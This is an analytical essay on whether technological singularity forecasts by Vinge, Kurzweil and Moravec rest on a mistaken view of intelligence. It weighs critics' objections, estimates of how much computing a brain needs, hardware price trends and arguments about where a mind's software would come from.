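# Do singularity forecasts misunderstand intelligence?

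## The forecasts and the objection to them

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines smarter than humans drive change too fast, or in too strange a direction, for humans to foresee. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the word this sense in the 1980s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made it famous. Vinge said he would be surprised if the singularity came after 2030. Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029, meaning a machine that matches humans across the range of mental work, and the singularity by 2045.

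Critics have long answered that such dates rest on a wrong or narrow account of intelligence. They say the forecasters measured something that machines have in plenty, chiefly calculations per second, and mistook it for thought. The critics disagree about what the forecasters left out. Some say it was experience, others the body, and others a kind of judgement that nobody can write down as rules. Depending on which critics are right, the singularity may arrive decades later than Kurzweil predicted, never arrive, or arrive on the date he predicted.

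### What the forecasters predicted

I. J. Good, a British statistician, proposed the mechanism in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than itself, which could design a better one again. Good called this sequence an "intelligence explosion". He also predicted, in a passage reprinted in Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), that such a machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. None was, but this does little to weaken his argument, which doesn't depend on when the first one arrives.

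In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the raw computing power of the brain, took the rate at which computers were improving, and projected that hardware for roughly human performance would exist by 2010. Vinge recounted this forecast in Zorpette and Horgan's *The Singularity* (2008), a special report of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. If computers fall short of the brain by a factor G, and their power doubles every T years, the gap closes after T × log₂ G years. A thousandfold shortfall takes about ten doublings, or fifteen years at a doubling time of eighteen months. Because the time depends on the logarithm of G, underestimating the brain's power tenfold makes the forecast only about five years too early at that doubling time.

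This gives a date for hardware, but a forecast about minds needs a second premise. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that AI programs tend to improve as fast as researchers' machines do. He now expected cheap hardware to match the brain in the 2020s and human-level AI to arrive in 2040, so even he allowed more than a decade between the two.

Vinge wrote his 1993 paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. He listed several routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. All but the biological route depend heavily on better hardware. Hardware had improved steadily for decades, and Vinge said he based his forecast "largely on this trend". He expected superhuman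 intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had mocked AI enthusiasts for having already made such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates. He would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. In 2008 he repeated the 2030 limit, barring catastrophes.

Kurzweil (2001) rested his case on a wider trend. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* plots 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century by speed per thousand dollars. He found that the doubling time had shrunk from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to one year by the time he wrote. By his count, Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, described only the fifth technology to sustain the trend. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and another technology to continue the trend. He attributed the trend to a general law that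 progress compounds because people use each generation of technology to make the next.

He then extended the argument from computing to progress as a whole, assuming that its rate doubles every decade. His most quoted figures follow from that assumption. The first decade would bring twenty years' worth of progress at today's rate, the next decade forty, and the first half of the third another forty, so a century of progress would fit into 25 calendar years. By 2100, the total would be about 20,000 years' worth. Extending the argument this way is a large step, because speed per dollar has a unit and anyone can look it up, whereas the rate of progress in general depends on which inventions one chooses to count.

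Kurzweil gave the years 2029 and 2045 in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and kept both in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). The dates are sixteen years apart because he defines the singularity as the point where machine intelligence significantly exceeds all human brainpower combined, which is far more than one machine equalling one person. Vinge's window is for the first intelligence greater than human, and Moravec's 2010 date was only for the hardware. Because these dates are for different things, refuting one does not refute the others.

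### What the forecasters conceded

The charge that these men mistook speed for thought is only partly true. Vinge expected the software to be "a tricky process", with false starts and much experimentation, and concluded that self-aware machines would probably not appear until hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. He also wrote that the singularity might never come. Single neurons might compute far more than most people suppose, as a minority at a 1992 workshop on thinking machines conjectured, or the philosopher John Searle or the physicist Roger Penrose might be right to argue against machine minds. In that case, Vinge wrote, improvements in hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed to sustain them, and the world would have very powerful computers that never became self-aware.

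By 2008 Vinge had conceded a little more. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, had suggested that computation may be the wrong metaphor for what the brain does. In Zorpette and Horgan, Vinge answered that a profound mistake about the nature of thought could be a "showstopper", though he added that the relevant research covers much more than formal computation. He also acknowledged that using trends for outright forecasting invites embarrassment.

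Kurzweil called processing power necessary but not sufficient. His idea of human-level intelligence included musical and artistic ability, moving through the physical world, and responding properly to other people's emotions. Vinge and Kurzweil had already accepted the psychologist Steven Pinker's objection, also in Zorpette and Horgan, that processing power is not a "pixie dust" that solves every problem. They disagree with their critics about how much work remains once the hardware exists and whether more hardware helps with it.

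### Hawkins's objection

Jeff Hawkins objected in 2008 that belief in runaway machine intelligence "is based on a naive understanding of what intelligence is". Hawkins had co-founded the handheld-computer firm Palm and later Numenta, which was building a computer memory system modeled on the human neocortex. These words appear in *intelligence explosion* (2018), a copy of an encyclopedia article whose editors marked them as needing a citation. In the abridged text of Zorpette and Horgan, Hawkins reaches the same conclusion in other words.

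He argued by analogy with a computer that could design computers that were faster than itself. It might speed up improvement for a while, he said, but computers can only get so big and so fast, so people would end up in the same place a bit sooner and "there would be no singularity."

This is an odd argument about intelligence because it does not depend on what intelligence is. Matter and energy are finite on any theory of mind. The analogy also does not settle how high the limit is. As *intelligence explosion* points out, a year of thinking would take about thirty seconds if thought could run a million times faster than it does in a human head. People living alongside a machine that fast could hardly tell it from one with no limit.

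Much also depends on the words "a bit". The same article works through a case with a fixed limit of thirty successive redesigns, each of which doubles a machine's performance. Human engineers who need three years for each redesign finish in ninety years. If the machine does the work instead, and each redesign takes half as long as the one before, the total is 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on, or just under six years. Both routes reach roughly a billion times the starting performance, but the second gets there 84 years earlier. This result depends entirely on the halving, which is an assumption chosen for illustration. If redesigns stayed equally hard and each still took three years, the machine would also need ninety years.

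Hawkins separately remarks that intelligence is largely defined by experience and training, not just by brain size or algorithms. If he is right, a newly designed machine still has to learn before it is competent, and the time this takes need not halve with each generation. That is a serious reason to doubt runaway growth in intelligence, and a better one than the analogy.

Hawkins objected to the singularity forecasts, but he was not a sceptic about AI in general. He told *IEEE Spectrum* that people would build machines more intelligent than humans, that this might happen quickly, and that some of the machines would be creative and self-aware. A reader who sees only his sentence about naivety could easily miss this.

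### Never, later, or without a runaway

Critics of the singularity make three claims that readers often confuse: that machines will never match the human mind, that they will match it later than forecasters expect, and that they will match it without a runaway increase in intelligence afterwards.

People who say the singularity will never happen usually cite Searle and Penrose. The neurobiologist Steven Rose, whom Zorpette and Horgan quote, takes a similar position, denying that a human psyche consists of algorithms that could be moved from flesh to silicon. If any argument of this type succeeds, there is no date to discuss. Faster chips and better test scores are weak evidence against such arguments, because their defenders never claimed that progress would be slow.

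"Later" is the claim that bears directly on timing, and Brooks held it in 2008. He regards human beings as machines and sees no reason in principle why people could not build a machine with human-level intelligence, emotions and even consciousness, but he strongly suspected that it would not happen before 2030. He named four abilities the machine would need: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He thought that achieving them might take ten years or a hundred. Little of this contradicts Kurzweil, whose date of 2029 is about a year from Brooks's earliest. The two differ mainly in how wide a range of dates each was willing to admit.

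Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who models mental processes on computers, went much further in the same issue. He thought life and intelligence were far more complex than believers in the singularity suppose, and doubted that it would happen in the next couple of centuries. After ChatGPT and the systems that followed it, he changed his mind and came to expect dramatic change in the near future. His reversal shows that the mind's complexity is a weak basis for estimating how many years the singularity will take, though it does not show that Kurzweil's date is right.

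Hawkins's own claim, "without a runaway", concerns what happens after human-level AI arrives, not when it arrives. It therefore bears on the sixteen years that Kurzweil allows between 2029 and 2045. Researchers were divided on this question well before the present systems existed. In a 2017 survey that *intelligence explosion* reports, 29 percent of responding authors from two leading machine-learning conferences called an intelligence explosion likely or quite likely, 21 percent put the chance at about even, and 50 percent called it unlikely or quite unlikely.

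Whether ruling out a runaway also rules out a singularity depends on how the singularity is defined. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), defines it as the moment when a machine can redesign itself to become more intelligent and its intelligence begins to grow exponentially, soon passing the human level by orders of magnitude. Hawkins denies that a singularity of this kind will happen. Brooks describes the singularity as "a period, not an event", in which machines improve generation by generation under ordinary economic and social pressure, and Hawkins could accept that without changing his position. Kurzweil's view falls between these two definitions. He writes of a "rupture in the fabric of human history", yet he insists that growth rates stay finite and that the curve has no mathematical break.

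### Whether it has already begun

In July 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that humanity was now in the singularity, and Elon Musk, who runs its rival SpaceXAI, said that it had arrived. In August Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe, said it had started on 1 January. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that it had begun that year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious and placed humanity in the foothills of the singularity. Altman, Musk, Clark and Hassabis all help to run companies that build AI systems, which is a reason to ask exactly what they are claiming.

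Altman, at least, claimed less than the word "singularity" suggests. He described a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, much as he had in his 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity". This is close to Brooks's period of gradual improvement and does not require the self-sustaining growth in Walsh's definition. It is also much weaker than Good's condition, a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Kurzweil's threshold is higher still, since he requires more intelligence in machines than in all of humanity. Because their definitions differ, he and Altman could agree on every fact about the machines of 2026 and still date the singularity nineteen years apart.

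## How much computing a mind needs

Of the singularity forecasts, Kurzweil's date for hardware has the clearest arithmetic. He predicted that by about 2023 a person could buy the processing power of a human brain for $1,000. He calculated that year from a curve for the price of computing and an estimate of how much computing a brain does. A critic who thinks the brain is more intricate than Kurzweil supposed is disputing the estimate, and we can calculate how many years a higher estimate would delay the date.

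### Kurzweil's calculation

Kurzweil gives the mathematics in "The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited", an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to existing computing power. These two assumptions give ordinary exponential growth, with a constant doubling time. He then assumes that the resources people devote to computing also grow exponentially, which speeds up the growth of knowledge and shortens the doubling time each year. He calls this double exponential growth.

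The appendix also considers faster formulas. If knowledge grew in proportion to its own square, for example, it would become infinite on a particular date. Kurzweil rejects this because matter and energy appear to be finite, and because a double exponential fits his data on twentieth-century machines. Writing S for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys, his fitted curve is:

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

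For 1900 the inner power equals 1, so the exponent is 6.00 − 11.00, or −5, and $1,000 bought about one calculation every 28 hours. For 2000 the exponent is 20.40 − 11.00, or 9.4, which means about 2.5 billion calculations per second. For 2023 the inner power is 3.4 raised to the power 1.23, or about 4.505, so the exponent is 6.00 × 4.505 − 11.00, or about 16.03. The curve therefore passes 10¹⁶ (10 quadrillion) calculations per second, Kurzweil's estimate for the brain, at about the start of 2023. The doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to eleven months in 2023.

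His figure of 10¹⁶ is for functional simulation, which means reproducing what each brain region does without copying every neuron in detail. In *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008), he used a figure twice as large, which he said was based on brain regions that researchers had already simulated. This method takes a region whose job a program can do, counts the program's calculations, and scales up to the whole brain.

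Kurzweil also gives a higher figure, 10¹⁹ calculations per second, for a simulation that captures the important nonlinearities in every neuron and connection, meaning the ways in which a cell does more than add up its inputs. He multiplies 10¹¹ neurons by 10³ connections each, 10² signals per connection per second, and 10³ calculations per signal. One calculation per signal would give the lower figure, 10¹⁶, which he used for his predicted dates.

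Kurzweil needs more than the curve to arrive at the year 2045, and AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the remaining steps from his book. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing. One year's new hardware then performs 10²⁶ calculations per second, as many as ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ each. Kurzweil does not count this as the singularity, which he places in the mid-2040s, when $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second and a year's new hardware has a billion times the computing capacity of all human brains together.

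AI Impacts objects that the argument gives no reason for choosing a billion, and that it is unclear why machines equal to all of humanity would not disrupt the world in the early 2030s. The numbers also differ from those in the appendix, where the curve passes 10¹⁷ around 2026 and does not reach 10²⁶ until 2049. The year 2045 depends on a judgement about how much machine intelligence is needed to transform the world, and is less precise than the formula suggests.

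### What an underestimate costs

At a symposium in 2000, Edward Rothstein granted that technological change keeps speeding up, but suggested to Kurzweil that the brain might be "many orders of magnitude more intricate than you think". Kurzweil replied that even a large error would hardly matter. *Information Technology Symposium* (2000) records his estimate that being off by a factor of a thousand would add 9 years to his forecast, a factor of a million would add 17, and a factor of a billion would add 26.

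The formula he published five years later gives similar answers. The table compares its results with what would happen if $1,000 bought 10¹⁶ in 2023, as he predicted, and that amount then kept doubling every two years.

| Calculations per second a brain needs | Kurzweil's error | Year on his curve | Delay he gave in 2000 | Year if power doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | none | 2023 | none | 2023 |
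| 10¹⁹ | a thousand | 2031 | 9 years | 2043 |
| 10²² | a million | 2039 | 17 years | 2063 |
| 10²⁵ | a billion | 2046 | 26 years | 2083 |

At two years per doubling, a factor of a thousand takes about twenty years to make up, and a factor of a billion takes about sixty. Kurzweil's delays are shorter because he expects each doubling to come sooner than the last, so Rothstein's objection is much more damaging if the doubling time stays constant.

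Two years is a realistic doubling time for the computing power a dollar buys. Epoch AI, a research institute, studied graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021, the type of chip that runs most AI. The number of calculations per second that a dollar bought doubled every 2.46 years across all the processors, and every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning. Kurzweil had expected the doubling time to be close to one year by then.

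The same arithmetic applies to the dispute Vinge described at a 1992 workshop on thinking machines. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were within three orders of magnitude of the brain. At eighteen months per doubling, that gap would have closed in 2007. Another minority, who rated the computing power of single neurons much more highly, thought hardware might fall short by as much as ten orders of magnitude. Closing a gap that large would take 33 doublings, or until 2042. Most participants accepted Moravec's estimate of ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032.

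So experts whose estimates of the brain's computing power differed by a factor of ten million differed by only 35 years on the date. However, Vinge expected hardware progress to stall if the second minority was right, so he did not treat 2042 as the date in that case. Calculations like the one in Kurzweil's reply to Rothstein assume that the doublings continue for as long as the forecast requires.

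### Evidence on the brain

The most thorough survey of the question is by Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote it for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, measured computing in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on a pair of numbers. He consulted more than thirty experts and compared four ways of making an estimate:

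- Count the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do.
- Scale up from a part of the brain whose work artificial systems can already approximate, as Kurzweil did.
- Use the brain's energy supply, and the physical minimum of energy that computing requires, to set an upper limit.
- Use the rate at which the brain moves information around as a clue to how much it computes.

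Carlsmith relied mainly on modelling the brain's mechanisms and arrived at a plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software, and he saw less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ is within the range, and his 10¹⁹ is above it. Carlsmith gave less weight to scaling up from one brain region, because it is unclear what the visual cortex is doing and the retina may not resemble the rest of the brain.

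These are the judgements of one careful outsider, Carlsmith, who trained as a philosopher. He notes that neuroscientists have no consensus on the matter, and warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers. His figures mostly concern how much computing is enough for a mind. The minimum is harder to establish, because a cleverer method than the brain's might need far less.

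Much of the remaining disagreement is about single neurons. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe how the number of operations needed to simulate a neuron depends on the model. The simplest common model, in which incoming current accumulates, leaks away and triggers a spike at a threshold, takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond. A model that tracks the flow of sodium and potassium through the cell's membrane takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand. Simulating 10¹¹ neurons, without the connections between them, would take 4 × 10¹⁴ to 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with the simple model and 10¹⁷ with the detailed one, at a thousand operations per millisecond for each neuron. Dividing each neuron into a thousand separately modelled compartments raises the detailed model's total to about 10²⁰.

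Whether a mind needs this much detail is an open question. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs. People who define intelligence by what a system can do will accept a simulation, and so a lower estimate of the computing required. Even people who want an emulation do not know which biological details it must include.

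In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) found a way to measure how complicated one neuron is. They fed simulated inputs to a detailed computer model of a rat cortical pyramidal cell, a large type of neuron, and recorded when it fired. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict the firing to the millisecond from the same inputs. A network with a single hidden unit could do this almost perfectly for a simple leak-and-threshold model neuron, but only a network with seven layers of 128 channels each gave a good fit for the pyramidal cell.

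The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers and attributes most of the difficulty to NMDA receptors, channels in the cell's branches that respond differently depending on the voltage around them. When the team removed these receptors, a network with one hidden layer was enough. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a summary from the Hebrew University brain centre where the team worked, puts the result at roughly 600 to 900 artificial neurons for each cortical neuron.

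This finding seems to undermine any estimate that treats a neuron as a simple unit, but Kurzweil had already counted connections instead of cells. Passing signals between two layers of 128 channels takes at least 128 × 128 multiplications. Six such steps every millisecond come to about 10⁸ multiplications per second for one neuron, which gives a rough total of 10¹⁹ for 10¹¹ neurons. This matches Kurzweil's own higher figure, which his curve reaches about eight years after 10¹⁶.

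The true requirement could be higher or lower. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* applied the same test to human pyramidal cells and found them harder to imitate than the corresponding rat cells at every network depth tested. But *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions* reports that a single-layer model captured a simulated cerebellar granule cell, the most numerous type of neuron in the human brain, with 95 percent accuracy. The Hebrew University experiment also imitated a computer model rather than a living cell, and its network ran several orders of magnitude faster than that model. According to ELSC, researchers do not yet know how much of a neuron's computing ability the brain uses.

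Newer publications have not narrowed the range. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) estimates 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, but it assumes that each neuron needs a thousand to ten thousand operations per step and that the steps run at a neuron's maximum firing rate. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) adopts 10¹⁶, cites estimates from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, and concludes that the question has no canonical answer.

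Other recent work takes its figure from Carlsmith. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses his 10¹⁵ unchanged. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, starts from the same number and raises it to the equivalent of about 3 × 10¹⁶ for the hardest tasks, with two orders of magnitude of uncertainty on either side. Because these works share a source, their use of 10¹⁵ doesn't show that independent measurements agree.

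### What $1,000 buys

The trend in computing prices is easier to check than the brain's computing power. In 2026 Epoch AI calculated how much performance buyers of AI chips had received per dollar since 2023. It measured performance in bit-operations, the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers they work on. Dividing by 16 bits, a common size for numbers in AI work, gives 3.5 × 10¹³ operations per second for $1,000 in early 2023 and about 8.8 × 10¹³ at the end of 2025.

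Kurzweil's curve overestimated computing performance per dollar by a factor of about 300 in the year for which he predicted brain-level hardware. By the end of 2025 the factor was about 1,250, because the curve more than doubles every year, while actual performance per dollar had grown by 49 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years. Counting lower-precision 4-bit operations would reduce the 2025 error to a factor of about 300. Epoch's figures also overstate the hardware's performance per dollar, since they use the speeds on specification sheets and leave out the cost of the server around the chip.

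Kurzweil's own recent figures fall short of his forecast too. He told Science Friday that a dollar now bought 135 billion calculations per second, or 1.35 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. In Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, he said half a trillion, or 5 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. The larger number fits better with the 75-quadrillion-fold improvement since 1939 that he cites in both places, but it is still only a twentieth of the 10¹⁶ he predicted for 2023.

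In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, however, Kurzweil also lowered his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10¹⁴ operations per second. By that standard, his forecast for $1,000 of hardware came true almost on time, but only because the hundredfold cut made up for hardware improving less per dollar than he had predicted. The cut is defensible, since the new estimate is within Carlsmith's range and Kurzweil had told Rothstein in 2000 that his figure was on the high side. But the forecast is weaker evidence for his method than it would have been if it had met the original target.

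If prices keep to Epoch's trend and a calculation means a 16-bit operation, $1,000 will buy Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ calculations per second in about 2032, Kurzweil's original 10¹⁶ in about 2037, and 10¹⁹ in the mid-2050s. Given the uncertainty in the trend, the date for 10¹⁶ could fall between 2035 and 2042.

These years matter less than they seem to, because the $1,000 budget is arbitrary. It suits a forecast about personal computers, but the first human-level AI could run on a machine that costs far more. At late 2025 prices, the chips needed for 10¹⁶ operations per second cost about $115,000, and those needed for 10¹⁹ cost about $115 million. If a forecast underestimates the brain's computing a thousandfold, a budget a thousand times larger cancels the resulting delay.

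Large computers reached the relevant range some time ago. Carlsmith noted in 2020 that Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about a billion dollars, performed 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is above the top of his range, though nobody considered it a mind. The AI chips that Epoch counted for the last quarter of 2025 cost about $60 billion and could together perform some 5 × 10²¹ operations per second. That is five times the level Carlsmith thought a mind was unlikely to need, although no one could run all those chips as one machine.

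A computer also needs enough memory and fast communication, but Carlsmith assumed for his estimate that neither would ever slow it down. Zanichelli and colleagues report that in simulations of mammalian brains, the main hardware limits are now the amount of memory and the rate at which data can move between chips. The estimates of computing needs are all for running a mind that already exists. Training a system usually takes far more computing than running it. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an image-recognition network used 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture, while training it had taken 10¹⁹, a billion times as many.

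### Four ways to move the date

The quantity a forecaster should extrapolate can depend on what intelligence is. If intelligence is mainly the ability to learn from few examples, a chart of calculations per second for $1,000 tracks the wrong quantity, and extending it gives no date. Some forecasters now extrapolate the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete instead.

It can change the amount a mind needs, as Rothstein's objection does, and as the research on pyramidal cells might.

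On some accounts of intelligence, a mind also needs more than processing power. It needs software, as Kurzweil accepts, and Hawkins's emphasis on experience and training implies that it needs time to learn. The date of the singularity then depends on whichever requirement takes longest to meet, and cheaper chips bring it forward only if they help meet that one.

Finally, how someone defines intelligence can change the test they use to decide whether machines have it. Kurzweil expects a machine to pass the Turing test, in which judges must mistake it for a human in conversation, by 2029. He does not expect the singularity until machines have a billion times humanity's processing power. Someone who thinks intelligence includes fixing a sink or comforting a child would reject the Turing test and wait longer to call a machine intelligent, even if they agreed with all his hardware forecasts.

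Waiting for a few more doublings answers only the objection that a mind needs more computing than Kurzweil assumed. His reply to Rothstein on that point is sound in principle, though at the pace Epoch measured, a thousandfold increase takes about seventeen years, not nine. The reply does not address the objections that he extrapolated the wrong quantity, left out a requirement or chose the wrong test, because those do not depend on how much computing the brain does.

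## Where the software of a mind comes from

Steven Pinker's 2008 remark that processing power is no "pixie dust" applies above all to software. Anyone who uses hardware to predict when human-level AI will arrive also has to explain where its software will come from and how long people will take to get it.

In *Steven Pinker*, a later interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Pinker accepted that a neural network, a program made of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, could in principle do what a human brain does if it were suitably engineered. He doubted that size alone could give such a network structure and knowledge. In humans, he said, natural selection did the equivalent of the engineering.

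### Allen and Greaves's argument

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and later a brain research institute in Seattle, turned this worry into a full argument with his colleague Mark Greaves. Their essay "The Singularity Isn't Near" appeared in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks the argument into premises, which run roughly as follows:

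- Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware.
- People can get that software by understanding the brain in scientific detail, by duplicating a brain, or by building something equivalent from scratch.
- Understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of science, and no such acceleration is visible.
- Duplicating a brain takes more than a good scan, because a modeller must also know how each part behaves.
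- Building an equivalent from scratch is a distant prospect, because AI research is far from the goal and is not improving exponentially.

If all five premises are true, human-level AI will not arrive by 2045. Allen and Greaves expected people at the end of the century to still be wondering whether the singularity was near. But the argument fails if any one of the three routes turns out to be fast.

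They supported the premise about understanding with the history of neuroscience, arguing that its big discoveries came irregularly. Their examples included long-term potentiation (the lasting strengthening of a connection after heavy use) and the arrangement of cortical cells in columns. They argued against duplication by saying that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, a comparison that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes.

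Their best-known idea is the complexity brake, the claim that understanding the mind gets harder as people learn more about it. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* reproduces the passage in which they say that deeper study of natural systems requires increasingly specialised knowledge and increasingly complicated theories. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their main example, that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find among neurons.

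The brake slows progress without stopping it. If each level of understanding takes b times as much work as the one before, and the amount of research people can do doubles every T years, then a new level takes T × log₂ b years. For example, if each level takes twice as much work as the last and research capacity doubles every ten years, scientists complete one level every ten years. Exponentially growing effort therefore produces steady progress, which is much slower than Kurzweil expected.

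This gives no date, because nobody knows how much harder each level is or how many levels there are. AI Impacts makes a similar complaint about the whole essay. Without comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI, a reader cannot tell whether slow progress towards a distant goal will fail to reach it by a particular year.

The writer Lincoln Cannon attacked a different premise in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011). He argued that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand, so a copied brain could work even if its makers could not explain it. Allen and Greaves's bird analogy is a fair answer to this if the scan records only anatomy, but a weaker one if researchers can also record what the parts do and fit a model to the recordings.

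### The genome argument

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen had apparently not read *The Singularity Is Near*, which he wrote partly to answer the charge that software was "stuck in the mud" while hardware improved quickly. He also cited a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. This is good evidence that software can improve faster than hardware when the program's task can be specified, but nobody could write an equivalent specification for a mind.

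Kurzweil's main reply to the complexity brake was that the brain's design must be fairly simple because it has to fit in the genome. Human DNA has about three billion base pairs at two bits each, which he counts as 800 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive, with one sequence recurring hundreds of thousands of times, so it compresses well. His estimates of the compressed size vary. Edge's *One Half an Argument* gives 23 million bytes, and *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* gives 30 to 100 million. In 2010 he settled on about 50 million and assigned half of that to the brain. He equated those 25 million bytes with a million lines of code, a size that software companies handle routinely.

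The argument does refute one reading of Allen and Greaves's claim that "every structure has been precisely shaped by millions of years of evolution". A brain has about 10¹⁴ connections. Recording which of 10¹¹ neurons each one leads to would take about 37 bits per connection, or 460 trillion bytes in total. That is more than half a million times the size of the uncompressed genome, so evolution cannot have specified the connections one by one. Kurzweil argues that the genome instead specifies processes that begin with a good deal of randomness and then organise themselves.

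In Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*, the developmental biologist PZ Myers denied that the genome encodes the brain's design. He said the genome contains a collection of molecular tools, with conditional rules that make cells respond to their surroundings, and the brain develops as the cells interact. Biologists understand only a tiny fraction of those interactions. Myers argued that Kurzweil would have to simulate all of development to get from the genome to a brain.

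Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to build a brain from its genome, and that he had cited the byte count only to rebut people who thought a brain would need trillions of lines of code. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, replied that the count fails even for that purpose, because the size of a seed puts no limit on the complexity of what grows from it. Similarly, the number of transistors in a processor doesn't show that the operating systems and games it runs are simple, and a perfect copy of the processor would not include the games.

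Myers is right about the adult brain, which contains a lifetime of information that was never in the genome. Kurzweil can accept this, since he expects his machines to learn too. His argument is weaker where he infers that people will find the program soon because it is short. The ten-digit combination of a safe fits in five bytes, but a burglar who has to guess it faces ten billion possibilities. There are 2 to the power of 200 million different programs of 25 million bytes, and knowing their length doesn't help anyone identify the ones that think.

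*The Singularity, AI and IEEE* (2008) supports this point by citing Eric Baum, a physicist turned computer scientist. Baum holds that evolution compressed a huge amount of information into our genes and brains, and that AI would have to replicate the process somehow. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2020 that the nervous systems of all animals over evolutionary history had performed about 10⁴¹ operations. If AI builders had to repeat evolution's search in full, they would have no hope of meeting Kurzweil's dates.

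### Kurzweil's theory of the cortex

Kurzweil hoped to avoid the search by copying the brain's design. He told Myers that people would reverse-engineer the brain's basic principles within two decades, and he thought this was manageable because so much of the brain repeats. By his estimate, the cerebellum, which helps to control skilled movement, repeats one module of four neuron types about ten billion times. He thought the neocortex, the folded outer layer that does most of our abstract thinking, also consisted of one pattern-recognising module repeated many times.

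Kurzweil developed this idea in *How to Create a Mind* (2012), which proposes that the neocortex consists of about 300 million pattern recognisers of roughly a hundred neurons each, arranged in a hierarchy. At the bottom, a recogniser responds to a feature such as a horizontal stroke. Its output feeds a recogniser for the letter A, which feeds another for the word "apple". Signals also run downwards. Once a reader has seen A, P, P and L, the recogniser for "apple" lowers the threshold of the one for E, so that even a smudged E triggers it. In this account, learning consists of linking recognisers into new patterns, and Kurzweil thought the same mechanism handled everything from detecting edges to understanding irony.

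Some evidence supports a common mechanism. In people blind from birth, part of the cortex that normally processes vision takes on language instead, which would be surprising if each region could do only one job. Myers granted that the cortex repeats similar elements, but argued that each pyramidal neuron is as individual as a snowflake and that these differences matter, so a uniform array of identical modules would not work as a brain.

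The psychologist Gary Marcus reviewed Kurzweil's book for *The New Yorker* in 2012 and found the theory neither new nor tested. Jeff Hawkins had published a similar account of the neocortex in 2004, and computer scientists had been building hierarchies of pattern recognisers for decades. Marcus also objected that Kurzweil ignored most of what psychologists had learned about minds. One can describe almost any behaviour in terms of layered pattern recognisers, so it is hard to say what observation would count against the theory.

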